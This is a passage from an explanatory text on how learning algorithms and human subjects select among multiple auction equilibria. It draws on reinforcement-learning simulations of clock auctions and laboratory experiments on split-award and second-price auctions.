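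We can't tell neighbouring equilibria apart by distance alone, so it is worth estimating m twice, once from the lowest winning bid and once from the highest bid, using the earlier formula that links the two. For example, if the lowest winning bid is 3.8, the highest bid should be 4.44. If the two estimates differ by more than the sampling error, the run has not reached any equilibrium in the family.

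After a small change to the bids, the learners may return to the same equilibrium, settle at a neighbouring one or move far away. If they settle at a neighbouring one, learning keeps them on the continuum of equilibria but does not select a point on it.

To test whether differences between runs matter, we can pair the strong bidder's strategy from one run with the weak bidder's from another and check whether the pair is an equilibrium. Suppose one run reached Equilibrium 1 and another reached Equilibrium 3. The strong bidder from Equilibrium 3 always bids 5, so against the weak bidder from Equilibrium 1, who never bids more than 4⅓, she pays ⅔ more than she needs to. In the opposite pairing, a weak bidder with value 0 bids 4 and sometimes wins, which costs him 4. But if two runs both reached Equilibrium 2 and the weak bidders differ only in losing bids that keep the strong bidder from bidding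 below 4, every pairing is still an equilibrium.

### What a thousand runs of a clock auction found

Greg d'Eon, Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown took several of these precautions in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated clock auctions in which two bidders compete for two kinds of radio licence. They studied what the auctioneer should do when both bidders ask to give up licences in the same round and granting every request would leave some unsold. The auctioneer could take the bidders in random order and process each bidder's whole request, or process the requests one licence at a time.

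D'Eon and colleagues used two very different algorithms. Counterfactual regret minimisation keeps a separate record for every situation a bidder might face, while proximal policy optimisation uses a neural network. They ran each algorithm on 25 sets of bidder values under each rule, with ten random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) per set, for a total of 1,000 runs. They discarded 24 runs in which the bidders' utility losses added up to more than 0.1. Of the rest, 904 had reached exact equilibria. They established this by converting each strategy into one that always takes its most likely action, then searching for every profitable deviation.

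Different seeds often led to different equilibria of the same game. If bidders had at least three possible sets of values, processing one licence at a time could lead to longer auctions and higher revenue, but also less total value. Looking at only one equilibrium of each game would have led to very different conclusions about the rules. A thousand runs provide only 20 for each combination of values and rule, so an equilibrium reached in up to 14% of a game's runs could be missing from the results.

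A bidder who is sure to lose may be indifferent between dropping out at once and staying in and raising her rival's price. To settle such choices, D'Eon and colleagues added small "secondary rewards", which were penalties between zero and one in each round, larger when a bid looked less profitable at current prices. They removed these penalties before calculating utility losses. They also trained the regret-based algorithm against opponents who acted at random 1% of the time, to discourage equilibria that need perfect coordination. In a comparison of four versions with 100 runs each, more runs reached exact equilibria with the secondary rewards. The random actions slowed convergence at first but made no difference later.

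Both devices are refinements, so they can influence which equilibrium is selected. Suppose the strong bidder always bids 10 in the second-price auction with values of 10 and 6. A tiny bonus for losers who bid low would lead the weak bidder to bid 0, leaving the seller with nothing, whereas a tiny bonus for losers who bid close to their value would raise the price to 6. A researcher has to repeat the runs with a different bonus to find out whether learning or the bonus selected the equilibrium.

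Technical limits can create equilibria too. When d'Eon and colleagues capped the auction's length and penalised everyone if it reached the cap, weak bidders learned to threaten to keep bidding until the cap, and stronger bidders gave up a licence to avoid the penalty.

### Should frequency count?

D'Eon and colleagues advise against ranking equilibria by how often they appear, because the algorithm affects which ones are likely to turn up. They recommend reporting the whole range of outcomes instead. This is sensible for an auctioneer comparing rules, since her bidders may play an equilibrium that the algorithm rarely finds.

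It is still reasonable to argue that learning can show which equilibrium is likely, as they acknowledge when they discuss equilibria that are hard to find. If many different learning rules reach equilibrium A from widely spread starting points, and reach equilibrium B only when they start very close to it, then bidders with no particular reason to start near B are unlikely to end up there. A large basin of attraction under many rules is better evidence than frequent convergence under one, because the peculiarities of a single algorithm can't explain it.

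But the algorithms have to differ in ways that could affect which equilibrium they reach. Five gradient methods that all use smooth neural networks may share a bias towards straight bid functions, so 500 runs divided among them may add little to 100 runs of one. If the aim is to generalise to other algorithms, each algorithm counts as one observation. Even if five algorithms were drawn at random from all the reasonable ones and all agreed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that end elsewhere would be 45%. In practice, researchers choose algorithms that are convenient and tend to converge. Changing how an algorithm explores can also reverse the selection, so the set has to include different kinds of exploration.

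Algorithms that agree in a small auction may not agree in a larger one. When d'Eon and colleagues added a third bidder and another licence, the regret-based algorithm reached an exact equilibrium in 36 of the 46 runs they could check. Almost all the checkable runs of proximal policy optimisation were far from equilibrium.

A large basin of attraction is also weak evidence of which equilibrium bidders with a shared history will play. Two suppliers that have divided a buyer's orders for years start close to that arrangement, even if a learning algorithm starting from random bids would rarely reach it.

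### People in the split-award auction

The best comparison between people and algorithms comes from the split-award auction, where two suppliers can share an order or compete for all of it. Kokott, Bichler and Paulsen (2017), in *Combinatorial First-Price Auctions*, ran it in a laboratory using the costs from the learning runs multiplied by 100. In the two-supplier version, 46 students in Munich played 15 rounds for money, with a randomly chosen opponent in each round.

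On this scale, NPGA always ended close to pooling at 70, the best equilibrium for the suppliers. If suppliers never quote less than their costs, the lowest possible pooling price is about 54. People shared the order in only 44.9% of auctions, at an average price of 62.3 for half the order. The buyer paid 130 on average, compared with the 140 it would have paid if the suppliers had pooled at 70.

Many of the other 55% of auctions were failed attempts to share the order rather than instances of the winner-takes-all equilibrium. Only 9% of bidders asked so much for half the order that they ruled out a split. In the other auctions that went to one supplier, the winner asked on average for 68.8 for half the order and 135.5 for all of it, while the loser asked for 78.3 and 157.1. Two halves would therefore have cost the buyer 147.1, more than the winner's price for the whole order. If the loser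 had asked for 66 for half, the buyer would have split the order. A winner whose costs were 36 for half and 120 for the whole order would then have earned 32.8 instead of 15.5, and the loser would have earned something instead of nothing.

The experiment gave little sign that practice would have solved this. The share of split orders stayed about the same over the 15 rounds, and many participants kept pursuing either half the order or all of it, although ten of the 46 significantly lowered their prices for half the order. Fifteen rounds are very few compared with the 34 billion simulated auctions in each NPGA run, so people might eventually have come closer to the algorithm's result. But suppliers in real procurement auctions seldom get nearly that much practice.

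People may not reach an equilibrium even when it is the only one. Kokott and colleagues also tested a version in which the buyer gradually raises her offers until a supplier accepts. Pooling at 70 is then the only equilibrium, yet people split the order only 64% of the time, at average prices of 74.8 for the first half and 77.2 for the second.

Adding a third supplier to the original auction changed the outcome. All 170 valid auctions ended in a split, and the buyer paid 75.5 on average, close to the 78 that theory predicts if the suppliers compete for the two halves. Winner-takes-all is still an equilibrium with three suppliers, and neither equilibrium is better for suppliers at every cost level. But one supplier can no longer prevent a split, because the other two can each take a half.

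This is the strongest evidence of selection by people in these experiments, but it comes from only three independent observations, because the 36 participants played in three separate groups and learned from others in their own group. With three observations, the upper bound on the chance of another outcome is 63%. It would be 1.7% if all 170 auctions were independent. The three-supplier auction would be a good test for learning algorithms, since it has two known equilibria and a clear result to compare with.

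### People in asymmetric second-price auctions

Avery and Kagel (1997), in *Second-Price Auctions with Asymmetric Payoffs*, tested a wallet game with two bidders. Each bidder knew one of two amounts between $1 and $4. The item was worth the sum of the two amounts to one bidder, and a dollar more than that to the other, the advantaged bidder. In an equilibrium with continuous, increasing bid functions and no dominated bids, the advantaged bidder always wins and bids at least $3 more than a disadvantaged bidder with the same information would.

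Advantaged bidders won 62% of the auctions among newcomers and 71% among returning participants. Even among returning participants, the estimated difference in bids was only between $0.86 and $1.52. Advantaged bidders earned an average payoff within about 5 cents of the best possible against their actual rivals. Disadvantaged bidders lost an average of 13 cents per auction and would have earned 16 cents more with the best response.

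Experience moved both sides towards equilibrium, but slowly, partly because of the feedback bidders received. Avery and Kagel looked at cases where a disadvantaged bidder had lost an auction and would have lost money by winning it. Experienced bidders bid more aggressively next time in 69% of cases if the winner had made a profit, but in only 20% if the winner had made a loss. Seeing the winner profit encouraged them to overbid, even though they had been right to lose. These bidders hadn't reached any equilibrium, so the experiment shows the direction in which they were moving but not which equilibrium people select.

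In other second-price auctions, people seem to favour different equilibria. In *Auctions with Leaks about Early Bids*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues studied two bidders whose private values are drawn from the same distribution. The second bidder sometimes sees the first one's bid before she bids. If his bid is above her value, she should lose, but her losing bid sets the price. She may bid her value, bid just below his bid to make him pay as much as possible, or bid the seller's minimum to let him pay as little as possible. Each choice belongs to a different equilibrium, and none requires a weakly dominated strategy.

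About 61% of these losing bids matched one of the three patterns. In a first-price auction, where losing bids don't affect the price, 43% did, so much of the 61% may be coincidence. Each bidder tended to stick to one pattern, but the pattern varied across bidders.

The first bidder's behaviour may not reveal a mixture of strategies among second bidders. Suppose values are uniform from zero and bidders are risk-neutral. When a leak shows second bidders that they can't win profitably, half of them bid just below the first bidder's bid and the other half bid zero. Fischer and colleagues show that the first bidder should then bid his value, as he would if every second bidder were truthful. Yet after such a leak, he pays either almost his whole bid or nothing.
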